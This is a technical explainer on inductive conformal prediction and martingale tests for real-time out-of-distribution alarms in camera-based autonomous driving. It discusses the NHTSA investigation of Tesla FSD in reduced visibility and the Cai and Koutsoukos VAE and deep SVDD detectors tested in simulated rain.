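# Inductive conformal prediction for real-time out-of-distribution alarms in autonomous driving

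## Why one frame is not enough to raise an alarm

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing when a running machine-learning system's inputs no longer resemble its training data. In autonomous driving, the inputs are mostly camera images, which often change with weather or light. Inductive conformal prediction, a statistical method from the early 2000s, can be used to build such a detector. Engineers set aside a collection of normal images, score how unusual each one is, and rank every new image against the collection. An image that scores higher than nearly all of them is suspect. The method limits false alarms under any scoring rule, as long as every ordering of the data is equally likely. Video from a moving car violates that assumption, and a single image is also weak evidence for stopping a car.

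### Camera images in bad conditions

Fog scatters light from a distant car and adds stray light to the image, so the car's contrast falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 20 metres ahead keeps about 55% of its contrast and a car 50 metres ahead only 22%. Raindrops on the glass distort and blur whatever is behind them, and wet asphalt reflects headlights where the training images showed dry grey road. Low sun can saturate part of the sensor, leaving no detail in that part of the image. In darkness the sensor collects so little light that random noise becomes visible in the image, and longer exposures blur anything that moves.

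A person driving into fog notices that the road has disappeared, but a deep neural network processes any image of the right size in the same way. It is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the outputs are right on example images. A network that estimates the distance to the car ahead still returns a distance when the image shows only fog. A network that sorts images into classes typically returns probabilities that add up to one even when no class fits. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) point out that such networks do well on new data from the same source as their training data, but that the error rate measured during design may no longer apply once the data change, and that a typical network cannot properly estimate whether an input is familiar. In *Efficient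 Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) describe a steering network that performed accurately in its training conditions but drove a simulated car into a side wall in heavier rain.

### The Tesla reduced-visibility investigation

On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after a car entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

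At that point the agency was asking broadly whether the software reacts properly when visibility drops. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, the deeper stage of a defect investigation, which can lead to a recall. By then the suspected defect was in the warning system. Tesla had developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to give up radar, to recognise when the camera images have deteriorated and alert the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes reviewed so far the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and the number of vehicles involved had grown to an estimated 3,203,754. The agency had six more incidents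 to examine. Tesla had begun work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes do not yield a failure rate, because they leave out every foggy or sunlit drive on which the detector worked, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have hidden other crashes. An engineering analysis is also not a finding of defect. The case tells us more about the problem than about conformal prediction, since nothing in the agency's documents indicates that Tesla uses that method. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla of 2 July, NHTSA asks how many training examples of fog, glare and airborne dust went into the detector. This suggests a classifier that learns to recognise particular conditions, whereas a conformal detector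 needs only examples of normal driving.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) treats the investigation as still under way and lists no recall from it.

### The terms of the problem

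*In-distribution* data come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same mix of roads, hours, weather and cameras. All other data are *out-of-distribution*, or OoD. Whether an input is OoD depends on the training set, so heavy rain is OoD for a network trained on dry roads but ordinary for one trained on a winter of driving in Bergen. OoD also differs from poor visibility as NHTSA defines it. The agency's definition excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear, and it notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. A statistical detector uses only the resulting image, so a legible night scene is OoD if the training images were all taken in daytime.

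A single image does not reveal the distribution it came from, so a detector gives it an *anomaly score*, called a *nonconformity score* in the conformal literature, which is higher the stranger the image is relative to the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos give a simple example, the average distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours among the training images. To interpret a score of 37, the detector compares it with the scores of a *calibration set*, normal data that the engineers keep out of training and score in advance. Images used to train the scoring model tend to get low scores, so comparing against them would make new images look strange. If 37 exceeds 99% of the calibration scores, the frame ranks among the strangest 1% of normal driving. The conformal p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one, apart from a small correction. The frame may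 still be normal, because about 1% of normal frames score that high.

A *false alarm* is an alarm on normal data, a *missed detection* is a shift that raises no alarm, and *detection delay* is the time, or the number of frames, between the start of the shift and the alarm. NHTSA asks about all three in its letter to Tesla. It requests counts of false positives and false negatives, the time between an obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it, and the further time until the driver receives an alert. It also asks how the rate of missed detections changed whenever Tesla modified the software to produce fewer false positives.

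### Seven hundred and twenty alarms an hour

The simplest monitor treats each frame on its own and raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose engineers set the threshold so that 1% of normal frames exceed it. A camera running at 20 frames a second delivers 72,000 frames an hour, so the monitor would raise 720 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, or one every five seconds on average. At 10 frames a second, it would still raise 360. Ramakrishna and colleagues put the typical interval between samples in real systems at 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is 10 to 20 frames a second.

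How disruptive an alarm is depends on what it triggers. Cai and Koutsoukos want it to trigger a switch to a different controller or to human supervision. A car that did this every five seconds would be useless, so they reject the single-frame detector as oversensitive. If the alarm is only a message on a screen, drivers will soon learn to ignore it. Designers then also have to decide how forcefully to warn the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

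A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms, but the monitor then takes longer to detect real shifts. To get down to one false alarm an hour, the per-frame rate has to be 1 in 72,000, about 0.0014%. A rank can represent so small a share only if the calibration set holds roughly 72,000 frames. If normal scores followed a bell curve and fog raised every score by two standard deviations, a 1% threshold would flag 37% of the foggy frames, while a threshold of 1 in 72,000 would flag 1.4%, or about one frame in 70. With the stricter threshold, the first alarm would come on average three and a half seconds into the fog, by which time a car moving at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) would have travelled about 105 metres.

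The monitor can detect the fog more reliably by combining several frames. If the monitor in the same example averages the last ten scores, and we assume for now that the frames are independent, random variation partly cancels and the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √10. Once all ten frames are foggy, the fog shifts the average by as much as it shifts a single score. The monitor then detects the fog with a probability of about 98%, still allowing one false alarm an hour. Ten frames take half a second, in which the car travels 15 metres.

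Half a second is still a delay, and fainter shifts take much longer to detect because the number of frames needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. A haze that raises the scores by only half a standard deviation requires 160 frames for the same 98%, or eight seconds and 240 metres. Judging frames singly would take far longer, more than seven minutes on average. Shortening the window means accepting more false alarms or missing the haze, while lengthening it delays the response to a sudden fog bank, because the first foggy frames are averaged with mostly clear ones. Better statistics can improve this trade-off, and much of the research on conformal alarms tries to do so, but any method needs time to detect a weak signal in noisy scores.

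A usable monitor therefore has to raise few false alarms, respond after a short delay, and finish its computation before the next frame arrives. It has at most the 50 to 100 milliseconds between samples, and it shares the car's computer with the networks that do the driving. Cai and Koutsoukos say it should need about as much time and memory as those networks do. Some textbook scores don't meet this requirement. To use the nearest-neighbour distance, for example, the car would have to store the training images and search them for every frame.

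### A shuffled deck and a roll of film

The arithmetic for pooled frames assumed independent draws. Conformal prediction requires only *exchangeability*, the weaker assumption that the data would be equally probable in any order. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck are not independent, since an ace on top makes a second ace slightly less likely, but they are exchangeable, since every ordering of the 52 cards has the same chance. So if someone ranks the cards from 1 to 52 by any rule, the last card in the deck has a 1 in 52 chance of ranking highest.

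The same reasoning applies if we replace the cards with 99 calibration frames and one new frame. If all 100 frames are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new frame has exactly a 1% chance of having the highest score. An alarm that sounds only when this happens has a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, however the scores are distributed. A poorly chosen scoring method leads to missed detections, but it does not raise the false-alarm rate.

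Consecutive video frames are closely related. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 metres a second moves only a metre and a half between frames, so the second image shows the same lorry and the same smear on the windscreen as the first. If the shadow of a bridge pushes one normal frame into the top 1% of scores, it will probably do the same to the next several. The expected number of false alarms is still 720 an hour if each frame has a 1% chance of raising one, because expected counts add up whether or not the frames are related. But the alarms arrive in clusters, and a monitor that pools evidence across frames can't distinguish a cluster of high scores from fog. Averaging ten nearly identical frames also removes hardly any noise, so the 98% in the example was too optimistic. Shuffling the calibration set does not fix this, because the frames being tested still come from one drive,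 in order, even though the calibration frames may be a fair mixture of many drives.

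## From ranked scores to a test over a sequence, 2003 to 2015

The rule for 99 calibration frames and one new frame is a small case of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and their collaborators have developed since 1999. In *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003) showed how to measure, after each new item in a data stream, how strongly the data so far contradict exchangeability. Their test takes one p-value per item. About ten years later, two Swedish researchers, Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, used the same kind of p-value to flag suspicious movements of ships and other vehicles. The driving detectors compute each p-value as Laxhammar and Falkman proposed, then pass it to a test like the one from 2003.

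### A p-value from a held-out set

Conformal prediction in its original form adds each new item to the existing ones and recomputes every score. The Conformal Anomaly Detector, which Laxhammar and Falkman review and extend in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), uses this form. When a new track arrives, the detector scores every track against all the others, ranks the new one, and flags it if its p-value is below a threshold. This is practical when the score is a distance to the nearest neighbours. With a deep network it would mean retraining for every frame, and Cai and Koutsoukos trained their image model for 350 passes through 8,160 images. *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, by Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, describes the full method as computationally infeasible for deep networks.

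The inductive version, from 2002, trains only once. Engineers split the normal data into the calibration set and a *proper training set*, from which the scoring model learns. Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, brought the split to anomaly detection, and the resulting method is known as ICAD. If $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores are at least as high as the new frame's, the p-value is

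$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

Cai and Koutsoukos had 2,040 calibration images in their braking experiment. If 12 of those scored at least as high as a new frame, the frame's p-value would be 13/2,041, or 0.64%. The car has to store the trained model and the 2,040 scores, but not the images. Because the images are not used for training, the scoring model is probably a little worse than it could have been.

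### Why ranks bound the false alarms

Suppose the new frame is normal and exchangeable with the $n$ calibration frames. The engineers fixed the scoring model beforehand using other data, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places when the scores are sorted from highest to lowest. If it lands in place $j$, exactly $j-1$ calibration scores are above it, so $k = j-1$ and $p = j/(n+1)$. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \ldots, 1$.

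Now let the detector raise an alarm whenever $p$ is at most some level $\varepsilon$. This happens in the top $r$ places, where $r$ is $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down to a whole number. The false-alarm rate per frame is

$$P(p \le \varepsilon) = \frac{r}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

The rule counts tied calibration scores as "at least as high", which can only raise $p$ and make alarms rarer. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), a later detector for driving video, uses the same count.

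The bound depends on fixing the model before calibration. If engineers try five networks and keep the one that gives the calibration images the lowest scores, those scores are no longer exchangeable with new ones, and the bound is no longer guaranteed. The choice of inequality also matters. ICAD papers usually define an anomaly by $p < \varepsilon$ rather than $p \le \varepsilon$. With 99 calibration frames and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.01, so a detector with the strict inequality never raises an alarm.

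### Leaving out the "+1"

The "+1" includes the new frame's own score in the count of scores at least that high. Cai and Koutsoukos leave it out and define the p-value as $k/n$. With thousands of calibration images the two formulas nearly agree, but only $k/n$ can be zero. This happens when a frame scores higher than the whole calibration set, which by the rank argument has probability $1/(n+1)$ for a normal frame.

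A p-value of zero would mean that a normal frame could not score so high, but one of every $n+1$ does. The false-alarm rate then cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$ at any threshold unless the alarm is switched off. The error is also noticeable at ordinary thresholds if the calibration set is small. Cai and Koutsoukos used only 127 calibration images in their second experiment, on a steering network. At a level of 1%, the formula without the "+1" flags a normal frame if it ranks first or second among the 128 scores, including its own, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1.56%. The corrected formula flags it only if it ranks first, which gives 0.78%.

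A zero p-value is a worse problem once a detector multiplies evidence across frames, because the tests that follow divide by a power of $p$, and a single zero makes the result infinite. Assuming exchangeability, a normal frame would produce a zero every 102 seconds on average at 20 frames a second with 2,040 calibration images, and about every 13 seconds at 10 frames a second with 127 images. The formula as printed doesn't prevent this, although a programmer could easily add a fix. With the "+1", the smallest p-value is 1/2,041 or 1/128, which limits the evidence one frame can supply.

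### One calibration set, one false-alarm rate

The probability in the proof is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new frame. But a manufacturer draws the calibration set once and installs it in every car. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the bound holds on average over many researchers with different calibration sets, but may not hold for a researcher whose set is unlucky.

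When a detector has 99 calibration frames and sounds an alarm if a new frame scores higher than all of them, its actual false-alarm rate varies with the calibration set. The rate exceeds 2% exactly when none of the 99 frames is in the top 2% of normal scores. If the frames are independent, the probability of this is $0.98^{99}$, or 13.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate exceeds 3% for about one calibration set in 20.

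In general, the rate exceeds a value $E$ when at most $r-1$ of the $n$ calibration scores fall in the top share $E$ of normal scores. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, states the result in this binomial form. If scores have no ties, an equivalent statement is that the realised rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $r$ and $n+1-r$. Its mean is $r/(n+1)$, the rate from the proof. The table gives results for a nominal level of 1%, with hourly figures for a camera running at 20 frames a second.

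| Calibration frames | Mean false-alarm rate per frame | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | False alarms per hour over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 0.78% | 0.04% to 2.33% | 30 to 1,680 |
| 999 | 1.00% | 0.54% to 1.57% | 390 to 1,130 |
| 2,040 | 0.98% | 0.65% to 1.36% | 470 to 980 |
| 9,999 | 1.00% | 0.84% to 1.17% | 610 to 840 |

With 127 frames, the nominal 1% is a poor guide to the rate in any particular car. With 2,040, the range is tolerable, but the calculation assumes the calibration frames are independent. Two thousand frames from a few drives contain much less information than two thousand from separate drives, so the true range would be wider.

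Engineers can use a stricter threshold to get assurance about their own calibration set. If they use 299 independent calibration frames and raise an alarm only when a new frame outscores them all, the false alarm rate stays below 1% for 95% of calibration sets, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, based on a general inequality for averages, but it requires about 15,000 frames for the same assurance. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the bound holds at all thresholds at once for a chosen share of calibration sets. They find that this stronger guarantee sometimes reduces detection power.

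### No bound on missed detections

The proof assumes that the new frame is normal. If the frame is foggy, the rank argument does not constrain its score, so the proof guarantees no upper limit on the share of foggy frames that go undetected.

A valid detector can still be useless. If its score is a random number unrelated to the image, its ranks are uniform and its false-alarm rate is 1% per frame, as guaranteed, but it also flags 1% of frames in fog. If its score is constant, every calibration score ties with the new one, so $p$ is always 1 and the detector never raises an alarm in any weather.

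An anomaly score can also be lower for unusual images than for ordinary ones. Many detectors score an image by how badly a network reconstructs it, and thick fog removes the fine detail that makes street scenes hard to reconstruct. Such a detector could rank fog as more ordinary than a clear street and give it p-values close to 1. Conformal calibration works with any score, which is now promoted as an advantage. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* presents a package that adds the calibration step to existing anomaly detectors. But engineers can only find out whether fog raises the score by testing the detector in fog.

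The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all normal driving, so the false alarms may all fall in one kind of place. If tunnels make up 2% of normal frames and always score highest, half of all tunnel frames can raise an alarm while the overall rate stays at 1%. Vovk cites a proof that no useful method can guarantee the rate exactly for each individual input, unless that input has a positive probability of recurring. He also offers a version that calibrates separately within categories, which would help if the car can detect that it is in a tunnel.

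A p-value of 1% does not mean that the frame has a 1% probability of being normal. Suppose one frame in a thousand is foggy, and the detector flags half of the foggy frames and 1% of the normal ones. Out of a million frames, it flags 500 foggy ones and 9,990 normal ones, so about 95% of its alarms are false.

### Betting against normality

To combine evidence across frames, Vovk and colleagues imagined a player who starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each frame that its p-value will be small. If the data are normal and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the bets are fair and the capital is unlikely to grow large. A large capital is therefore evidence against normality. The running capital is called a *test martingale*, because mathematicians call a player's changing capital in a fair game a martingale.

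The rules of the bet are simple. The player chooses a number $e$ between 0 and 1 (not the base of natural logarithms), and each p-value multiplies the capital by $e\,p^{\,e-1}$. With $e = 0.5$ the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by five, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. With $e$ close to 1 the player hardly bets at all, and with $e$ close to 0 nearly everything rides on very small p-values. After $N$ frames the capital is the *power martingale*,

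$$M_N^{(e)} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} e\,p_i^{\,e-1}.$$

The game is fair because the average of one factor over a uniform p-value is

$$\int_0^1 e\,p^{\,e-1}\,dp = \left[p^{\,e}\right]_0^1 = 1.$$

Since the next p-value is independent of the earlier ones, the expected capital after the next frame equals the current capital, whatever has happened so far. The expected capital therefore stays at its starting value of 1. ICAD p-values come in steps of $1/(n+1)$ rather than taking any value in the interval, which makes the average factor slightly less than 1 and the test conservative.

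Nobody knows in advance which $e$ will work best, as it depends on how small the p-values will be. The *simple mixture martingale* avoids the choice by spreading the initial capital evenly over all values of $e$:

$$M_N = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} e\,p_i^{\,e-1}\,de.$$

Each portion of the capital has an expected value equal to its starting value, so the expected total is again 1.

Jean Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns the fair game into a bound on false alarms. For any $C \ge 1$,

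$$P(M_N \ge C \text{ for some } N) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

To see why, let the player stop as soon as the capital reaches $C$. Stopping early cannot make a fair game profitable, so the expected capital at any later time is still at most 1. If the player reaches $C$ with probability $q$, the expected capital is at least $qC$, since capital is never negative, so $q$ is at most $1/C$. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, recommend 20 and 100 as rules of thumb for $C$, which give false-alarm probabilities of at most 5% and 1%.

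These probabilities cover the entire sequence, however long it runs. With a threshold of 100, at most one drive in a hundred would have a false alarm, compared with 720 false alarms an hour from the frame-by-frame monitor at its 1% level. This guarantee requires the p-values to be independent and uniform for the whole drive.

### Ten p-values

Suppose ten consecutive frames all have a p-value of 0.05. None of them would trigger an alarm set at 1%. With $e = 0.5$, each frame multiplies the capital by $\sqrt{5}$, so it reaches 3,125 after ten frames. The best choice of $e$ in hindsight, about one third, would have given roughly 8,000. The mixture reaches about 2,100, around a quarter of that, because it doesn't know the best $e$ in advance. The mixture passes 20 at the fifth frame and 100 at the seventh, or after 0.35 seconds at 20 frames a second.

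If all ten p-values are 0.5, the power martingale with $e = 0.5$ falls to 1/32, while the mixture falls only to about 0.2, because the part of its capital bet with $e$ near 1 loses little. If the p-values are instead spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, which is closer to what normal driving should produce, the mixture falls to about 0.3.

If one frame in ten has a p-value of 1/2,041, the lowest that 2,040 calibration images allow, and the other nine have p-values of 0.5, the mixture ends at 0.85, well below the threshold of 20. The order of the frames does not affect this final value, because the formula depends only on the product of the p-values. But the order does affect the earlier values. If the frame with the lowest p-value comes first, the mixture rises immediately to 35, which is above the threshold.

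Ten identical p-values of 0.5 are themselves unusual. A camera frozen on an ordinary image would produce them, yet the mixture martingale would shrink. Both martingales grow only when many p-values are small. Fedorova and colleagues tried a more flexible martingale, which estimates from past p-values where they tend to cluster and bets on that. It was needed on 6,435 patches of satellite images, where the older martingales did not give satisfactory results. On 9,298 handwritten digits from US mail, the simple mixture did better, reaching $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ against $3.9 \times 10^{8}$ for the flexible martingale. Both values are far above any practical threshold, because the digits in their original order are not exchangeable. After the researchers shuffled the digits, both martingales ended at about 0.01.

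That last figure is a problem for driving. A camera at 20 frames a second delivers 9,298 frames in under eight minutes. If fog arrives when the capital is down to 0.01, the capital has to grow 10,000-fold to reach 100. Growth is also slow at first, because after a long normal stretch most of the remaining capital is in the part of the mixture near $e = 1$, where each bet changes it only slightly. Detectors for driving therefore restart the test on short windows or feed its value into a running total such as CUSUM.

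Restarting the bet removes the guarantee over a whole drive. If the player starts again with a capital of 1 every ten frames, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% in each window. An hour contains 7,200 windows, so the inequality allows an average of up to 72 false alarms an hour. For independent p-values, the actual chance that the mixture reaches 100 by the end of a window is much lower, about 1 in 4,000, which gives just under two false alarms an hour.

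### Online and inductive p-values

Everything since the first bet has assumed independent p-values. Vovk and colleagues obtained them by working *online*. Each new item joins the comparison set before the next one arrives, so the hundredth item is ranked among a hundred and the next among a hundred and one. If the data are exchangeable, the order of the first hundred gives no information about the rank of the next, so the ranks are independent. If the new score is in place $j$ of $n$ with no ties, the p-value is $(j - 1 + \theta)/n$, where $\theta$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to smooth out the steps between ranks. These p-values are exactly uniform as well as independent.

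In the inductive mode the calibration set never changes, so every new frame is compared with the same 99 or 2,040 scores. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) identifies this as the classical problem of comparing many samples with a single control, and notes that the shared control makes the p-values dependent. If the p-values were independent, two new frames would both have p-values of 1% once in 10,000 cases. With a fixed set of 99 calibration scores, this requires the two frames to have the highest two of the 101 scores, which happens once in 5,050 cases. For three frames the figures are one in a million and one in 171,700. A very high first score is partly a sign that the calibration scores happen to be low, which makes another high score more likely.

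Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two such p-values is exactly $1/(n+2)$. For 2,040 calibration images that is 1/2,042, which is negligible over ten frames but adds up over many. They calculate the effect for Fisher's method, which, like a power martingale with a fixed $e$, depends only on the product of the p-values. With three times as many new items as calibration items, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. By their formula, the rate would be 39% for an hour of 72,000 independent normal frames tested against 2,040 calibration frames, and it approaches 50% as the sequence grows. A long enough test eventually detects the chance differences between the calibration sample and normal driving in general, even without fog. A martingale that runs for hours against a fixed calibration set has the same weakness.

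A car could have independent ranks without retraining if it kept its scoring model and added each new score to the list. But a lasting shift would then become harder to detect as its own scores filled the list. If the list started with 2,040 normal scores, after 102 seconds of fog at 20 frames a second, half its scores would come from foggy frames. Even if every foggy frame outscored every normal one, new p-values would by then be spread between 0 and 0.5, and the alarm would fade even though the fog remained. Laxhammar and Falkman discuss a related problem with surveillance data, where unlabelled anomalies corrupt the comparison set. They suggest that a person check the flagged items and keep confirmed anomalies out, which is hardly possible in a moving car.

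So the driving detectors keep a fixed calibration set. Cai and Koutsoukos describe the resulting p-values as independent and uniform, although the theorem applies to the online mode. Sharing the set does little harm with 2,040 calibration images and windows of five to twenty frames. The similarity between consecutive video frames does far more harm, and the online mode would not remove it.

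## The first real-time driving detectors, 2020 to 2022

A camera running at 20 frames a second yields one new p-value every 50 milliseconds, and each frame closely resembles the last. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos at Vanderbilt University built two detectors that base each decision on several p-values. One makes several reconstructions of a single frame and computes a p-value from each. The other computes one p-value per frame and pools the most recent ones. The researchers tested both detectors in a simulation where a car has to brake for a stationary car as rain sets in.

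### Two seconds per frame

A ship's track is a short list of positions, so a computer can quickly compare it with thousands of others. A camera image is far larger: in the braking experiment, each had 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Finding a new frame's ten nearest neighbours among 8,160 training images therefore takes about 1.2 billion subtractions. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, timed this search at about two seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is about forty times the interval between frames.

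Both detectors replace the search with a neural network, so the time per frame depends on the size of the network and no longer on the number of training images.

### Ten reconstructions of one frame

The first detector uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which has two parts. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into 1,024 latent variables $z$. For each variable it returns a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, and the program draws a value from the curve at random. The decoder turns the 1,024 values back into an image. Training maximises

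$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right].$$

The first term is large when the decoder's images resemble the original. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's bell curves $q(z|x)$ differ more from a standard one, $p(z)$. Since 1,024 values cannot hold 150,528 arbitrary numbers, the VAE has to rely on regularities in its training images. A VAE trained only on dry roads and light rain reproduces heavy rain badly, especially the rain on the ground.

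For each new frame the detector goes through five steps:

1. The encoder computes the bell curves.
2. The program draws $N$ random points from them, and the decoder turns each point into a reconstruction. Cai and Koutsoukos tried $N$ = 5, 10 and 20.
3. Each reconstruction gets a nonconformity score, the sum over all pixels of its squared difference from the frame.
4. The program ranks each score against the 2,040 calibration scores, which gives $N$ p-values.
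5. The simple mixture martingale combines these into one number, $M_t$, and the program takes its logarithm.

The betting restarts with a capital of 1 at every frame, so $M_t$ depends only on frame $t$. If all ten p-values are at their minimum of 1/2,041, $M_t$ is about $9 \times 10^{18}$ and its natural logarithm is about 44. Ten independent p-values would justify such a large value, but p-values from reconstructions of the same frame are not independent, as Cai and Koutsoukos conceded in 2022.

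### CUSUM

To combine evidence across frames, the VAE detector uses *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to notice when a production process drifts. It keeps a running total,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. After an alarm the total goes back to zero. The designer has to choose two numbers. The allowance $\delta$ determines how strange a frame must be before it adds anything, and $\tau$ determines how much excess has to accumulate.

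One of the tested settings was $N = 10$, $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$. If all ten p-values of a frame are equal, the frame adds to the total only when they are below about 0.066. When they are all 0.05, each frame adds 1.7, so the alarm comes after 94 frames, or 4.7 seconds. When they are all 1/2,041, each frame adds 38, so the alarm comes at the fifth frame, after 0.25 seconds.

A short disturbance raises the total, which then falls back toward zero. In one normal episode, the VAE failed to reproduce a speed-limit sign, and the evidence rose until the car had passed it. The total cannot fall below zero, so it does not build up a deficit over a long stretch of normal driving, as a martingale does. But Ville's inequality gives no false-alarm bound for this total, so the designer has to find $\delta$ and $\tau$ by trial and error.

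CUSUM contributes more than the repeated reconstructions do. In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos found that the distributions of $\log M_t$ for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%. Alarms based on $M_t$ alone would therefore often be false, and Cai and Koutsoukos credit CUSUM with reducing false alarms to almost none.

### Distance from a learned centre

An autoencoder learns to compress images, and its use as an anomaly detector is a by-product. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed a network that learns the detection task itself, deep Support Vector Data Description or *deep SVDD*. The network $\phi$ turns each image into a point in a space of fewer dimensions, and training pulls the points for normal images towards a fixed centre $c$ by minimising

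$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \|W^{\ell}\|_F^2.$$

The second sum penalises large weights $W$. For a new frame, the nonconformity score is the squared distance from its point to the centre. Points for normal images should be close to the centre, and those for unusual images further away.

The network could minimise its training objective by mapping every image to $c$. If its layers include bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input, training can set all the weights to zero and let the constants produce $c$. The detector is then useless because every frame gets the same score. Cai and Koutsoukos follow the standard precautions of leaving out bias terms and bounded activation functions, and fixing the centre in advance as the network's average output before this stage of training. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) address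 the same collapse in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*.

Deep SVDD cannot generate variations of a frame, so it yields one p-value per frame. The detector computes the mixture martingale from the last $N$ p-values and raises an alarm when $\log M_t$ exceeds $\tau$. It does not need CUSUM, since the sliding window combines several frames. Cai and Koutsoukos justify the window by assuming that frames within a short interval differ mainly through random noise, though they accept that the p-values may not be independent.

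They later tried to choose the window length from data. In the braking simulation, the average correlation between nonconformity scores fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, and they took this as a reason to use windows of ten frames or more. But no two frames in a window of ten consecutive frames are more than nine apart. The measurement would support testing every tenth frame, and at 20 frames a second, a window of ten such frames would take about five seconds to fill.

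### Braking in simulated rain

The test used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a precipitation setting that runs from 0 to 100. The setting changes only the images and does not make the simulated road slippery. The car starts about 100 metres from a stationary car at 90 to 100 km/h. A perception network estimates the distance from the camera image, and a controller brakes to stop 1 to 3 metres short. The perception network and both detectors were trained on the same 8,160 images, with precipitation between 0 and 20. On new images from that range, the distance estimate was off by 0.56 metres on average.

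Each of the 200 test episodes began with precipitation between 0 and 10, which then rose for several seconds at a constant rate chosen at random. In 108 episodes it stayed in the training range, and these count as normal. In the other 92 it passed 20, and the detection delay is measured from that moment. In the example Cai and Koutsoukos illustrate, precipitation passed 20 after two seconds. The distance error grew to almost 11 metres, the controller didn't stop in time, and the car hit the obstacle.

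Both detectors detected all 92 shifts at every setting. The last column of the table shows how far the car travels during the delay at 95 km/h, the middle of the range of initial speeds.

| Detector | $N$ | $\delta$ | $\tau$ | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Average delay (frames) | Distance at 95 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 | 24 m |
| VAE | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 | 26 m |
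| VAE | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 | 25 m |
| VAE | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 | 25 m |
| VAE | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 | 23 m |
| VAE | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 | 24 m |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 | 20 m |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 | 28 m |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 | 19 m |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 | 23 m |
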